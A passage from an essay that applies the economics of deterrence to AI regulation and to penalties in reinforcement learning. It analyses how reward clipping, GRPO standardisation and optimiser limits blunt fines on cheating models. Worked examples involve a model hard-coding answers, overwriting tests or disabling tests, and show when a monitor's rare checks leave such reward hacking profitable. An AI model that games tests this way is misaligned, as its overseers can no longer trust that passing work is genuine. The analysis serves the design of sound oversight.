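| RAISE Act (later violation) | $3 million | 0.17 | impossible | impossible |
| RAISE Act before amendment (first violation) | $10 million | 0.05 | 1 | impossible |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $13 billion | $390 million | 0.0013 | 0.026 | 0.26 |

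A company with $13 billion in revenue takes in $10 million about every seven hours, so gains of this size are plausible. Under the two state laws, a single fine would be too small to offset them even if detection were certain. Several violations could bring several fines, and a developer might also lose customers or face lawsuits, so the total penalty could be higher than the table assumes. But the fines alone are a weak deterrent against violations that speed up a major release.

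The EU figures look much better, but they depend on the Commission imposing the maximum fine. Article 101 requires it to consider the gravity and duration of the infringement, so a single skipped test would probably bring a smaller fine, and the probability of detection needed to deter it would rise in proportion. The Commission also has few people to find violations. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

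The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). This penalty can cost a company far more than a fine, and it grows with the value of the market. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a similar sanction, in which a regulator slows down any AI company it catches neglecting safety in a race to develop a new system.

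Even that sanction deters only above a minimum rate of detection. Suppose two careful companies are equally likely to win, and a caught company has to stop. Against a careful rival, being careless raises a company's chance of winning from one half to one if it isn't caught, and lowers it to zero if it is. If only winning matters, the regulator has to catch carelessness more than half the time to deter it, because the company can't lose more than the prize it was cheating to get.

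### Catastrophes larger than a developer's assets

For large accidents, developers' wealth limits what they can be made to pay. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked which developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because they might have been able to raise the money from investors.

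Trout concluded that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem. The standard model assumes that a company cares only about its current assets, not about future profits or the race for market share. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. This is a reasonable point about accidents that cause around $20 billion in damage, but it doesn't help with much larger ones. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a one in ten thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $2 million a year.

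Insurance could close part of this gap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that leading AI companies could insure one another through a jointly owned mutual, sell some of the risk to investors as catastrophe bonds, and share any liability that bankrupts one of them. These arrangements would raise W, but no amount of money can compensate for the worst outcomes some researchers fear, such as human extinction.

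The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to charge developers for such risks before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system caused a smaller harm that a court can compensate, through conduct that could have led to disaster, the developer would pay punitive damages that reflect the expected cost of the disaster. Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current American law is an obstacle because it requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. He would replace negligence with strict liability. His framework also includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk he gave in February.

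In the example above, the developer escapes $98 million of expected liability each year. If its conduct also leads to a near miss in one year out of a hundred, a court could make up the difference by adding $9.8 billion to the damages for each near miss, which the developer can pay. If near misses happened only once in a thousand years, the court would have to add $98 billion, almost five times the developer's assets. The floor on p therefore applies to near misses too. In this example, they have to be about fifty times as likely as the catastrophe, or the damages would again exceed what the developer can pay.

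Critics object that developers could prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. A company that owes billions for a minor incident has a strong reason to fix whatever causes minor incidents, but the causes of a catastrophe may be different. Weil accepts that this is a problem, so he would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. This would direct the penalty at the right conduct if courts could tell which precautions do both, but they would have to judge that from a small accident, for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

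## Limits on penalties inside training algorithms

A model in training has no wealth to run out of, so a developer can set the penalty to any number. But training programs usually limit or rescale rewards, advantages and updates before changing the model's weights. Engineers added these steps to keep training stable, but the steps also determine how differently penalties of 5 and 50 affect the model.

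### Clipping and rescaling rewards

The simplest limit applies to the reward. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained networks to play seven video games whose scores differ greatly in scale (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013). During training, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how their 2015 system clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so that a reward of −50 became −1.

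Clipping rewards to the range [−1, 1] caps each penalty. If the fine is a separate reward of −F, the violator loses only 1 whenever F is larger than 1. The expected penalty is then 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 for the pair (0.02, 50), instead of 1. It is 0.05 for (0.05, 20) and 0.2 for (0.2, 5). If the program instead subtracts the fine from a task reward of 1 and then clips the total, a caught cheat's reward falls from 1 to −1, which doubles these figures. In both cases, the cap limits the penalty as an offender's limited wealth does, and sets a similar minimum for p.

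Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards so that they could use the same learning rate for every game. The learning rate scales each update to the program's weights. Without clipping, a game with scores in the thousands would produce far larger updates than a game with scores of one or two. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged a drawback: the program can't distinguish large rewards from small ones.

Normalising is a gentler method, in which the program divides every reward by a running estimate of how widely rewards vary. This doesn't cap penalties or updates, because a penalty of 50 is still fifty times as large as a reward of 1. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* rescaled its learned reward to a standard deviation of 0.05, and noted that changing the learning rate and one other setting would have had the same effect.

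Rare heavy fines increase the standard deviation by which rewards are divided. If one rollout in fifty loses 50 and the other rewards barely vary, the standard deviation is 50 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or 7. Dividing by it reduces the fine to about 7 and a task reward of 1 to 0.14. If one rollout in five loses 5 instead, the standard deviation is 2, and the same task reward shrinks to 0.5. The balance between fine and reward stays the same, but under the rare heavy fine the model learns the task more slowly unless the developer raises the learning rate.

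### Standardising within a group

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gives rollout i, with reward r_i, the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean) / SD,

where SD is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that eight rollouts would all score R, and the monitor fines one of them F:

1. The mean is R − F/8.
2. The fined rollout is 7F/8 below the mean, and each of the others is F/8 above it.
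3. The variance is [(7F/8)² + 7(F/8)²]/8 = 7F²/64, so the standard deviation is √7 × F/8.
4. The fined rollout's advantage is −(7F/8) / (√7 × F/8) = −√7, or about −2.65.

F cancels, so a fine of 50 has the same effect as a fine of 0.05. Each of the other seven rollouts gets an advantage of +0.38. The third step divides by eight, which gives the population standard deviation. Some programs divide by seven instead, and the fined rollout's advantage is then −2.47. With the population standard deviation, the fined rollout's advantage in a group of G is −√(G − 1), which is −3.87 for the groups of 16 that Wong and colleagues used and −7.94 for the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*.

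Groups with equal scores are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used the success rates on about 216,000 maths problems to calculate that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all incorrect. A single penalty in such a group would supply its entire training signal.

When scores in the group differ, the size of the fine matters up to a point. In the table below, three honest rollouts solve the task and score 1, four honest ones fail and score 0, and one cheat scores 1 minus the fine. The last column shows the cheat's advantage under RLOO, which leaves out the division.

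| Fine | Cheat, GRPO | Honest success, GRPO | Honest failure, GRPO | Cheat, RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.57 |
| 0.5 | +0.13 | +1.21 | −0.94 | +0.07 |
| 1 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.43 |
| 2 | −1.89 | +1.13 | −0.38 | −1.43 |
| 5 | −2.52 | +0.73 | +0.08 | −4.43 |
| 20 | −2.64 | +0.47 | +0.31 | −19.43 |
| 50 | −2.64 | +0.41 | +0.35 | −49.43 |

Raising the fine from 5 to 50 barely changes the cheat's advantage under GRPO, but it shrinks the gap between honest success and honest failure from 0.65 to 0.06. The model therefore learns almost nothing from the group about solving the task.

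Smaller penalties work more as a developer would expect. Wong and colleagues trained with GRPO, including the division by the standard deviation, and tried penalties of half, one and two times the reward for a correct answer. Light penalties did not stop the cheating, and heavier ones suppressed it better. The table suggests one reason: a cheating response that loses only 0.5 still has a positive advantage after being caught.

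The cap also means that (p, F) pairs with the same expected penalty, pF, no longer deter cheating equally. In the group above, an uncaught cheat has an advantage of +1 and a caught one at worst −2.65, so the average is negative only if p is above 0.27, however large the fine. GRPO therefore strengthens cheating on average at (0.2, 5), (0.05, 20) and (0.02, 50). Under RLOO the average is 0.57 − pF, or −0.43 for all three pairs, so training discourages cheating equally at each. If all seven honest rollouts fail, GRPO gives the cheat +2.65 if it is uncaught and −2.65 if it is caught, for any fine larger than the reward. The monitor then has to catch more than half of all cheats for training to discourage cheating on average.

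An experiment with a bonus instead of a fine supports this algebra. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Yu Wang (2026) trained language models on household tasks in a text simulation and added a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus accounted for most of the differences in reward within the group. At bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9 with no trend, and every run ended with almost no completed tasks. These advantages could exceed 2.65 because the program standardised up to 200 individual steps together. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of training without the bonus.

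Division can also magnify noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under GRPO, noise in the updates grows as the rewards for a prompt become more alike. This affects monitors that deduct a graded suspicion score. If eight honest rollouts all succeed and their scores have meaningless differences of about 0.01, GRPO turns those differences into advantages of around 1. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better results without the division when rewards were noisy and closely spaced, and little difference when they were sparse and reliable.

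### Variants that keep the size of a fine

Developers can drop the division and keep the rest of the algorithm. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced a variant, Dr. GRPO, that does this because the division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Bay and Yearick prove that the resulting advantage is the RLOO advantage times (G − 1)/G. If eight rollouts would score equally but one is penalized 50, its advantage is −50 under RLOO and −43.75 under Dr. GRPO. According to *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, updates without the division are approximately unbiased, apart from a constant factor. These variants therefore preserve the product pF on average.

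Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by output length. Under that division, each token of a 1,000-token answer receives a tenth of the penalty that it would receive in a 100-token answer, so a model could reduce the penalty on each token by writing a longer answer. With both divisions removed, incorrect answers became much shorter.

However, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that dividing by the standard deviation usefully adapts the step size to each prompt. Removing the division can harm training that combines several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) reports five training runs in which a small model learned to call software tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct formatting. The format was right in 76% of outputs with the division and in none without it, although average accuracy fell only from 30.2% to 29.3%. A penalty is another reward component, so a developer who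 removes the division to preserve the size of large penalties could run into the same problem.

DAPO, another popular variant, keeps the division and discards groups whose rollouts all score the same. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a version whose filter compares rollouts by whether their answers are correct. If a developer added fines without changing this filter, it would still discard a group of eight correct answers, along with any fines in it.

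GRPO with the division was still widely used in 2026. Bay and Yearick call GRPO the "workhorse" of training on tasks with checkable answers, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses the standard formula, as Wong and colleagues did in November. Alternatives are also in use. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers later work, lists Dr. GRPO and two other methods that drop the division and rely on clipping, data filtering or momentum for stability. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) drops the division because, in groups of two, dividing preserves only which rollout scored higher. Wang and colleagues chose RLOO without the division for their audit experiment, and their largest fines produced extreme negative advantages. These examples all come from published research, and the largest AI companies disclose little about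 the algorithms they use for their own models.

### Limits on each update

A large advantage that survives these steps can still meet limits on how far the weights move. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced one such limit in PPO, the method from which GRPO descends. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the current weights divided by its probability when the model generated the rollout. PPO maximises the average of

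min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where A is the advantage and ε is often 0.2. When A is negative, lowering ρ improves this expression only until ρ reaches 0.8. A token that started with a probability of 0.5 gets no further push from that rollout once its probability falls below 0.4, whether the fine was 5 or 50.

Clipping loosely limits each update rather than the size of the penalty. PPO typically makes several passes over each batch of rollouts. At the start of the first pass, ρ is 1 and clipping has no effect, so a fine of 50 pushes the probability down ten times as hard as a fine of 5 and may take it well below 0.4 in one step. If the program updates the weights only once per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, clipping never takes effect. When clipping does limit the updates, the number of fines matters more than their size. If each fined batch lowered the token's probability by exactly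 a fifth, it would take 18 such batches to bring it from 0.5 to below 0.01.

Schulman and colleagues added clipping because repeated updates on the same batch often changed the policy so much that they ruined it. They tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO scored 0.82 with clipping (ε = 0.2) and −0.39 without it. The negative score was largely due to a very bad result on one task.

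Gradient-norm clipping limits the whole update. The gradient g is the list of changes that a batch proposes for all the weights, and its norm ‖g‖ is its overall length. The program replaces g with

g × min(1, c/‖g‖),

where c is the longest gradient it allows. Wong and colleagues set c at 1. Suppose a fine of 5 contributes a gradient of length 10, a fine of 50 contributes one of length 100, and the rest of the batch contributes one of length 1 in an unrelated direction. After clipping, either fine produces an update of length 1, almost entirely in the direction of the fine. The heavier fine only reduces the share of everything else, from about 0.1 to 0.01. The fine keeps its weight relative to the rest of the batch, so this device caps an update and not a penalty. Without it, one unusual batch could undo a good deal of earlier training.

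The last step is the optimiser, which turns gradients into changes in the weights. Adam, a common choice, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, m, and of its square, v. Leaving out some small corrections, it changes the weight by

−η × m/√v,

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying every gradient by ten multiplies both m and √v by ten, so the change stays the same. A developer who multiplies all rewards and penalties by ten therefore achieves almost nothing. This scale-invariance lets weights with very different gradients learn at similar speeds, and without it the developer would have to tune the learning rate much more carefully.

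Raising only the fine changes the gradients on steps where a fine is imposed, but Adam limits how far the weights move. Wong and colleagues used a version that gives each new gradient a weight of 0.1 in the running average m, and its square a weight of 0.01 in the running average v. If a huge gradient G follows a long series of tiny ones, m and √v are both about 0.1G in size. Adam changes the weight by the learning rate η times m/√v, so the weight moves by about η, whatever the size of G. Later steps continue the movement as the averages decay, bringing the total change to about 10η.

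The high value of v also slows ordinary learning. After a gradient 50 times the usual size, ordinary gradients move the weight about a fifth as far as before, and it takes about 200 steps before they move it half as far. Adam caps the size of an update, so a very large fine can reach that cap and also slow learning from the next few hundred rollout batches.

These limits matter most when checks are rare. In the earlier example with a detection probability of 0.02, only about one step in four includes a fine. If gradient clipping shortens the gradients from four such steps to the same length, the gradient that Adam receives from the step with the fine is no larger than the others, even when RLOO passes on the full fine of 50.

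## When every offence carries the maximum penalty

A cap on penalties causes another problem when people can choose how serious an offence to commit. Stigler raised it in 1970 as his main objection to Becker. If the state executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, an attacker loses nothing more by killing the victim. If a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, he might as well steal $5,000. Stigler called the missing incentive to choose the lesser offence *marginal deterrence*, and argued that it requires penalties to rise with the seriousness of the offence.

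### Two offences and one maximum

Suppose a lesser offence brings a gain of g₁, does harm h₁ and carries a penalty of F₁. A worse offence brings a larger gain g₂, does more harm h₂ and carries a penalty of F₂. The probability of detection, p, is the same for both. A risk-neutral person who is going to offend anyway chooses the lesser offence only if

p(F₂ − F₁) > g₂ − g₁.

To deter an offender from choosing the worse of two offences, the extra expected penalty has to exceed the extra gain. If both offences carry the maximum penalty W, the extra expected penalty is zero and the offender always prefers the worse one.

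Each factory owner again has $50,000. An owner can tip a load at a remote bend in the river, which saves $900 and does $1,000 of harm. Tipping it beside the town's water intake saves another $600 in driving but does $10,000 of harm. A few owners are so far from a licensed site that they gain $1,600 more than the others from either offence. The table shows what each group does under four policies, with checks costing the same as before.

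| p | Fine at the bend | Fine at the intake | Most owners | Distant owners | Yearly cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $50,000 | $50,000 | tip at the intake | tip at the intake | $10,000 |
| 0.02 | $19,000 | $50,000 | tip at the bend | tip at the bend | $10,000 |
| 0.032 | $50,000 | $50,000 | comply | tip at the intake | $16,000 |
| 0.032 | $30,000 | $50,000 | comply | tip at the bend | $16,000 |

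With p at 0.02 and the maximum fine for everything, the expected fine of $1,000 keeps most owners away from the bend, but they gain $1,500 at the intake, so they tip there instead. Cutting the fine at the bend to $19,000 moves them back to the bend, where tipping does less harm, but then nobody complies. To make most owners comply, the state has to raise p above g₂/W, or 0.03, whereas 0.018 would be enough if the bend were the only place to tip. At the higher p, the graded fines cost no more than the flat ones and give the distant owners a reason to stay away from the intake.

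Grading also can't work when the probability p is less than (g₂ − g₁)/W, here 0.012, because the distant owners then prefer the intake even if tipping at the bend carries no penalty.

These limits come from the cap on fines. If owners could pay any fine, the state could lower p to 0.001 and charge $960,000 at the bend and $1.6 million at the intake, and the expected fines would be the same as in the last row. Stigler's objection therefore applies to a uniform maximum penalty, but not to heavy penalties in general. Polinsky and Shavell note that marginal deterrence follows automatically whenever the expected penalty equals the harm. If each gallon dumped does $100 of harm, a polluter whose expected fine is $100 for one gallon and $500 for five has the right incentive for each additional gallon.

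### How steeply penalties should rise

When a cap makes that impossible, the state has to decide which offences to punish below it. Polinsky and Shavell compare a model in which each person can commit only one kind of offence with one in which everyone can choose between two. In both, the worse offence should carry the maximum fine, for the same reason as when there is only one offence.

In the model where people can't switch between offences, the best fine for the lesser offence is h₁/p, as in Bentham's formula. The best fine is lower in the model where they can switch. A small cut below h₁/p leads some people to commit the lesser offence, but they gain about as much as the harm they do, so society loses almost nothing. The cut also leads others to switch to it from the worse offence, where they were doing more harm than they gained.

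Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, extend this to a range of acts that an authority monitors at a single rate. They find that expected penalties for the less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and that the law should permit some very minor acts. For the more harmful acts, expected penalties may rise faster or more slowly than the harm, depending on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment.

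If the state can choose a separate probability for each offence, the condition becomes p₂F₂ − p₁F₁ > g₂ − g₁, which can hold even when both penalties are at the maximum. Suppose tipping at the bend leads to a fine 2% of the time, and an inspector posted near the intake raises the probability there to 3.3%. With a fine of $50,000 for both, the expected fines are $1,000 and $1,650, and even the distant owners choose the bend. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of police who try harder to catch kidnappers who kill their victims than those who don't. The state can't set separate probabilities where the same patrol looks for both offences.

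Shavell made a similar point in a 1992 note on marginal deterrence, which Marvell and Moody (2001) cite in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*. Even if robbery and murder carried the same sentence, a robber would have a reason not to kill, because the police solve a larger share of murders. In 1997, American police cleared 66% of known murders and 26% of reported robberies, and victims did not report nearly half of all robberies. However, a dead victim can't identify the robber, so in some robberies killing may lower the overall chance of conviction, as Wilde argued in 1992.

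### Evidence from changes in sentencing

Twenty-four American states passed or strengthened "three strikes" laws between 1993 and 1995. Most required a life sentence, with no release for at least 25 years, for a third serious violent crime. An offender with two such convictions then faced a sentence for robbery close to the usual sentence for murder.

Marvell and Moody compared homicide rates in all 50 states from 1970 to 1998, allowing for differences in age, income, employment and prison population. Three-strikes laws were associated with 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run. Other crime hardly changed. The effect can be this large because murders are rare compared with other violent crimes. If one violent crime in a thousand turned into a killing because of the law, homicides would rise by about 17%.

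The pattern across states fits the explanation less well. California had sentenced 4,468 people under its law by July 1998, far more than any other state, yet the law showed almost no effect on its homicide rate. Many states that had hardly used their laws showed large increases in homicide. Marvell and Moody suggest that offenders in those states may have wrongly believed the law applied to them, and that deterrence and longer imprisonment may have offset the extra killings in California. Both are possible, but the states with three-strikes laws may also have differed from the rest in ways the study missed.

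Iyengar (2008), in *I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, made a closer comparison between people in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego who had the same past convictions in a different order, before and after California's law took effect in 1994. The order mattered because theft could not be a first strike, but any felony after a burglary conviction counted as a strike. A person convicted of burglary and then theft therefore had two strikes, while a person convicted of theft and then burglary had one.

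People facing a third strike became 28% less likely to commit another crime. But any felony would bring them a sentence of at least 25 years to life, and among those who did offend, the share committing a violent crime rose by about nine percentage points. Their crimes shifted from burglary and theft toward robbery and rape. Murder became less common, which Iyengar attributes to the death penalty, since murder still carried a heavier penalty than other crimes.

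The change could have come from a different mix of offenders, if the law deterred burglars and thieves more than it deterred violent criminals. Iyengar can't rule this out, and about three-quarters of the fall in crime came from non-violent offenders. Some evidence does point to people switching to worse offences, such as the growing number of rape cases that also included charges of burglary or theft.

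Iyengar estimates that the law prevented about 74,000 violent crimes a year through lower participation, and added about 21,000 through the shift towards violence. If these figures are right, the loss of marginal deterrence cancelled more than a quarter of the benefit, but a nearly flat penalty still reduced violent crime in California overall, although some offenders went to other states instead.

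*Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) studied kidnappings in Italy from 1960 to 2012. Deaths became more common after the state raised the penalty for kidnapping, which narrowed the gap between that penalty and the one for murder. The trend reversed after the state raised the penalty for murder too, which widened the gap again. This pattern is better evidence than a single increase in deaths would be, because a coincidence would have to occur twice to produce it.

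Bansal and Troiano (2025), in *Justice at What Cost?*, examined two American reforms that increased penalties for sexual offences. States made rape within marriage a crime at different times from the 1970s onwards, and homicides of spouses rose by about 27% afterwards. In the 2000s, some states introduced a minimum sentence of 25 years for sexually abusing young children, and child homicides rose by about 80%. They attribute these increases to offenders who kill the victim because the victim is the main witness.

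There are reasons to doubt the estimate for children. If the explanation is right, killings to silence a witness must have risen by an amount equal to four-fifths of all child homicides before the reform. The data come from a voluntary reporting system that states joined at different times and used unevenly. The marriage reform is also an imperfect test of severity because it criminalized an act that had been legal.

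Prison sentences provide more general evidence. In *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2017) used 50 years of data on American prisoners and found that steeper penalty schedules were associated with less severe crimes. In the published version (2019), they report that sentences rise faster with severity in states with a higher maximum penalty and lower monitoring costs. This agrees with the theory, since a higher maximum and a higher p both leave more room for a steep schedule.

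### Flat penalties in training

The same arithmetic applies to rewards in AI training, although this is an inference from how training works, not an experimental result. Suppose a model can cheat on a coding task in two ways. It can write the expected answers directly into the program, which passes the tests 70% of the time, or overwrite the tests, which does more damage and always passes. A pass earns a reward of 1, and the monitor catches either kind of cheating 20% of the time. Honest work succeeds one time in three on ordinary tasks and never on very hard ones. The table shows the average reward for each kind of cheating.

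| Penalty for writing in answers | Penalty for overwriting tests | Average reward, writing in answers | Average reward, overwriting tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 6 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

With a flat penalty of 4, honest work earns the most on ordinary tasks, at 0.33. On very hard tasks it earns nothing, so training favours overwriting the tests. With the graded penalties in the third row, training favours the milder cheat on those tasks instead. A flat penalty of 6 makes honest failure better than either kind of cheating, so the penalties no longer need to be graded. A flat penalty is therefore harmful mainly when p or the cap on the penalty is too low to make all cheating unprofitable.

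GRPO's standardisation complicates grading fines by severity. When only one rollout in a group is fined and the scores are otherwise equal, standardisation cancels the size of the fine, so grading has no effect. If a group of eight rollouts with otherwise equal scores contains one fined 5 for a small shortcut and one fined 50 for sabotage, the advantages are +0.11 for the shortcut, −2.63 for the sabotage and +0.42 for each of the six unfined rollouts. The heavy fine lowers the average so much that training slightly reinforces the shortcut, even though the monitor caught it.

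On long tasks, withholding all reward whenever the monitor finds a violation can leave a model with no deterrent against a second violation. Suppose a model has already edited a file that it was told to leave alone. If it works honestly after that, it completes the task 30% of the time. If it also disables the tests, it gets a pass 90% of the time. If the second violation doesn't change the probability of detection, p, the average rewards are 0.3(1 − p) and 0.9(1 − p). Disabling the tests therefore earns three times as much at every p below 1, because the first violation has already put the whole reward at risk.

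An extra deduction for the second violation would change this only if it were larger than 0.6(1 − p)/p, which is 2.4 when p is 0.2 and 29.4 when p is 0.02. Rare checks therefore require much larger steps between penalties, and a program that clips rewards may remove those steps.

Some of the training designs described earlier already grade their penalties, though not by harm. Under the audit fine that Wang and colleagues used, two cheats that inflate the proxy reward equally would incur the same penalty, even if one also damaged the user's files. The deduction in *hacktrace* grows with the detector's suspicion score, so an obvious but trivial shortcut could be penalised more heavily than well-disguised sabotage. To restore marginal deterrence, a monitor would have to assess how serious a violation is as well as whether one occurred.

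## When checks punish the innocent

A monitor that has to judge how serious a violation is can also be wrong about whether one occurred. Checks miss some violations, which the recall d already allows for, and they also produce *false positives*, or findings of guilt against people who did nothing wrong. Let α be the false-positive rate, the share of checks on compliant people that end in a penalty.

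### Deterrence when checks make mistakes

An owner who tips a load into the river faces an expected fine of adF, where a is the checking rate. An owner who pays for the truck faces an expected fine of aαF. Tipping adds only the difference between the two, so a risk-neutral owner complies when

a(d − α)F > g.

As before, suppose the checking rate is 0.25, the recall is 0.8, the fine is $5,000 and tipping saves $900. If inspectors never blame an innocent owner, tipping adds $1,000 to the expected fine, so the owner complies. Now suppose that inspectors mistake harmless run-off for waste in 10% of their checks on compliant owners. A compliant owner then expects to pay $125 in fines, so tipping adds only $875, and the owner tips. A fall in recall from 0.8 to 0.7 would have the same effect. Polinsky and Shavell credit Png with first emphasising, in 1986, that false convictions weaken deterrence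 too. If α were as high as d, tipping would not raise the expected fine at all, and no fine of any size would deter anyone.

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested how errors in punishment affect theft among students in Milan. Each student had €10 and could take another €10 from a stranger, at the risk of a €10 fine. When every thief paid the fine and nobody else did, 29% of the students stole. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81% stole. When every thief paid but so did half of the honest students, 87% stole. The fine only just cancelled the gain from theft, so either kind of error made stealing more profitable on average than honesty. The experiment supports the claim that errors weaken deterrence, but it doesn't show how much they matter when the penalty is well above the gain.

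In a second experiment, in which each student decided only once, the two errors differed more in their effect on theft. When thieves could escape, 75% of students stole, compared with 92% when honest students could be fined. Risk aversion can explain this, because an honest student who paid the fine had nothing left, while a thief who paid it still had €10. When Rizzolli and Stanca changed the starting amounts to remove this imbalance, false convictions no longer weakened deterrence more than false acquittals did.

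The effect on deterrence also depends on the type of mistake. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, distinguishes misjudging what someone did from blaming the wrong person. If a court might mistake a toy gun for a real one, a robber has less reason to bring the toy instead of a real gun. But people risk going to prison for a stranger's robbery whether or not they rob a bank themselves, so that risk doesn't change their incentive to rob, apart from some indirect effects that Lando considers small.

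Mistakes can also make people too careful. If a speed camera sometimes reads too high, a driver can avoid false fines by staying well below the limit. Lando notes that when people can adjust their behaviour gradually like this, moderate errors usually lead to too much caution rather than more violations.

### Leaving a lawful activity

The surest way to avoid a false fine is to stop doing anything that inspectors check. Suppose a factory owner earns $100 on each load after paying for the truck but faces an expected false fine of $125. The owner is better off closing, even though the factory harms nobody. Kaplow (2012) calls this effect chilling in *Burden of Proof*. His examples include doctors who avoid high-risk patients and companies that compete less aggressively for fear of antitrust cases.

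Raising the fine to restore deterrence makes chilling worse. A fine of $5,200 would stop the owner from tipping, but it would also raise the expected false fine to $130. Polinsky and Shavell describe a remedy from Png's article, which is to subsidise the activity. If the state paid every owner $130 a load, honest owners would stay in business, and tipping would still be unprofitable because owners would receive the subsidy whether or not they tipped.

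### When severity makes false positives worse

False positives don't rule out very heavy penalties for risk-neutral people. The table shows points along the equal-expected-penalty line for 10,000 loads that owners dispose of lawfully, assuming checks have a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Loads checked | Fine | Owners wrongly fined | Total wrongly paid | Expected loss per lawful load |
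|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | $5,000 | 125 | $625,000 | $62.50 |
| 625 | $20,000 | about 31 | $625,000 | $62.50 |
| 250 | $50,000 | about 12 | $625,000 | $62.50 |

Fewer checks mean fewer false accusations, which exactly offsets the larger fines. The extra expected fine for tipping also stays the same, at $937.50. Polinsky and Shavell therefore conclude that, if people are risk neutral, the maximum fine is still best even when checks are sometimes wrong. They extend the argument to prison, where rarer checks and longer sentences leave the total time served by innocent people the same or lower.

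Let M be the extra expected penalty that a violation brings, a(d − α)F. An innocent person's expected loss, aαF, can then be written as

M × α/(d − α).

Neither the checking rate nor the fine appears in the fraction, so for a given amount of deterrence, innocent people's expected loss depends only on the quality of the evidence.

This result fails if false accusations don't become rarer when the authority cuts its checks. Suppose mistaken complaints from neighbours lead to fines on one lawful load in 500, however many inspectors the state employs. The expected loss from these complaints is $10 a load if the fine is $5,000, but $100 a load if the fine is $50,000, which is enough to close a factory that earns $100 a load.

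It also fails if innocent people dislike risk. The last row of the table replaces many moderate wrongful fines with a few ruinous ones, and a risk-averse owner would pay to avoid that change. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people who obey the law often far outnumber those who break it, so sparing them this risk can justify a much lower fine.

The damage is greatest when the authority saves money by accepting weaker evidence. Suppose it replaces its inspectors with a cheaper test that catches the same 80% of violations but wrongly flags 40% of lawful loads. To keep the same deterrence with the same number of checks, the authority has to raise the fine from $5,000 to $9,375. The expected loss on a lawful load then rises from $62.50 to $937.50. An authority that tracked only how many violators it caught would notice no difference between the test and the inspectors.

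Convicting more people doesn't always deter more, either. In *Accuracy and Preferences for Legal Error* (2020), Mungan, Obidzinski and Oytana model a court that convicts whenever the evidence passes a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the conviction rates of both guilty and innocent people. At first the rate for the guilty rises faster, but each further cut convicts fewer additional guilty people for every additional innocent person. Deterrence is highest where the two rates rise equally fast, and lowering the threshold past that point weakens deterrence even though the court convicts more offenders.

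### Better evidence or more checks

An authority with money to spend can check more often or more carefully. Kaplow and Shavell's *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (1994) studies the value of reducing errors and how errors affect the best probability and size of penalties. Punishing the innocent and clearing the guilty both weaken deterrence, so greater accuracy can partly replace frequent checks and heavy fines.

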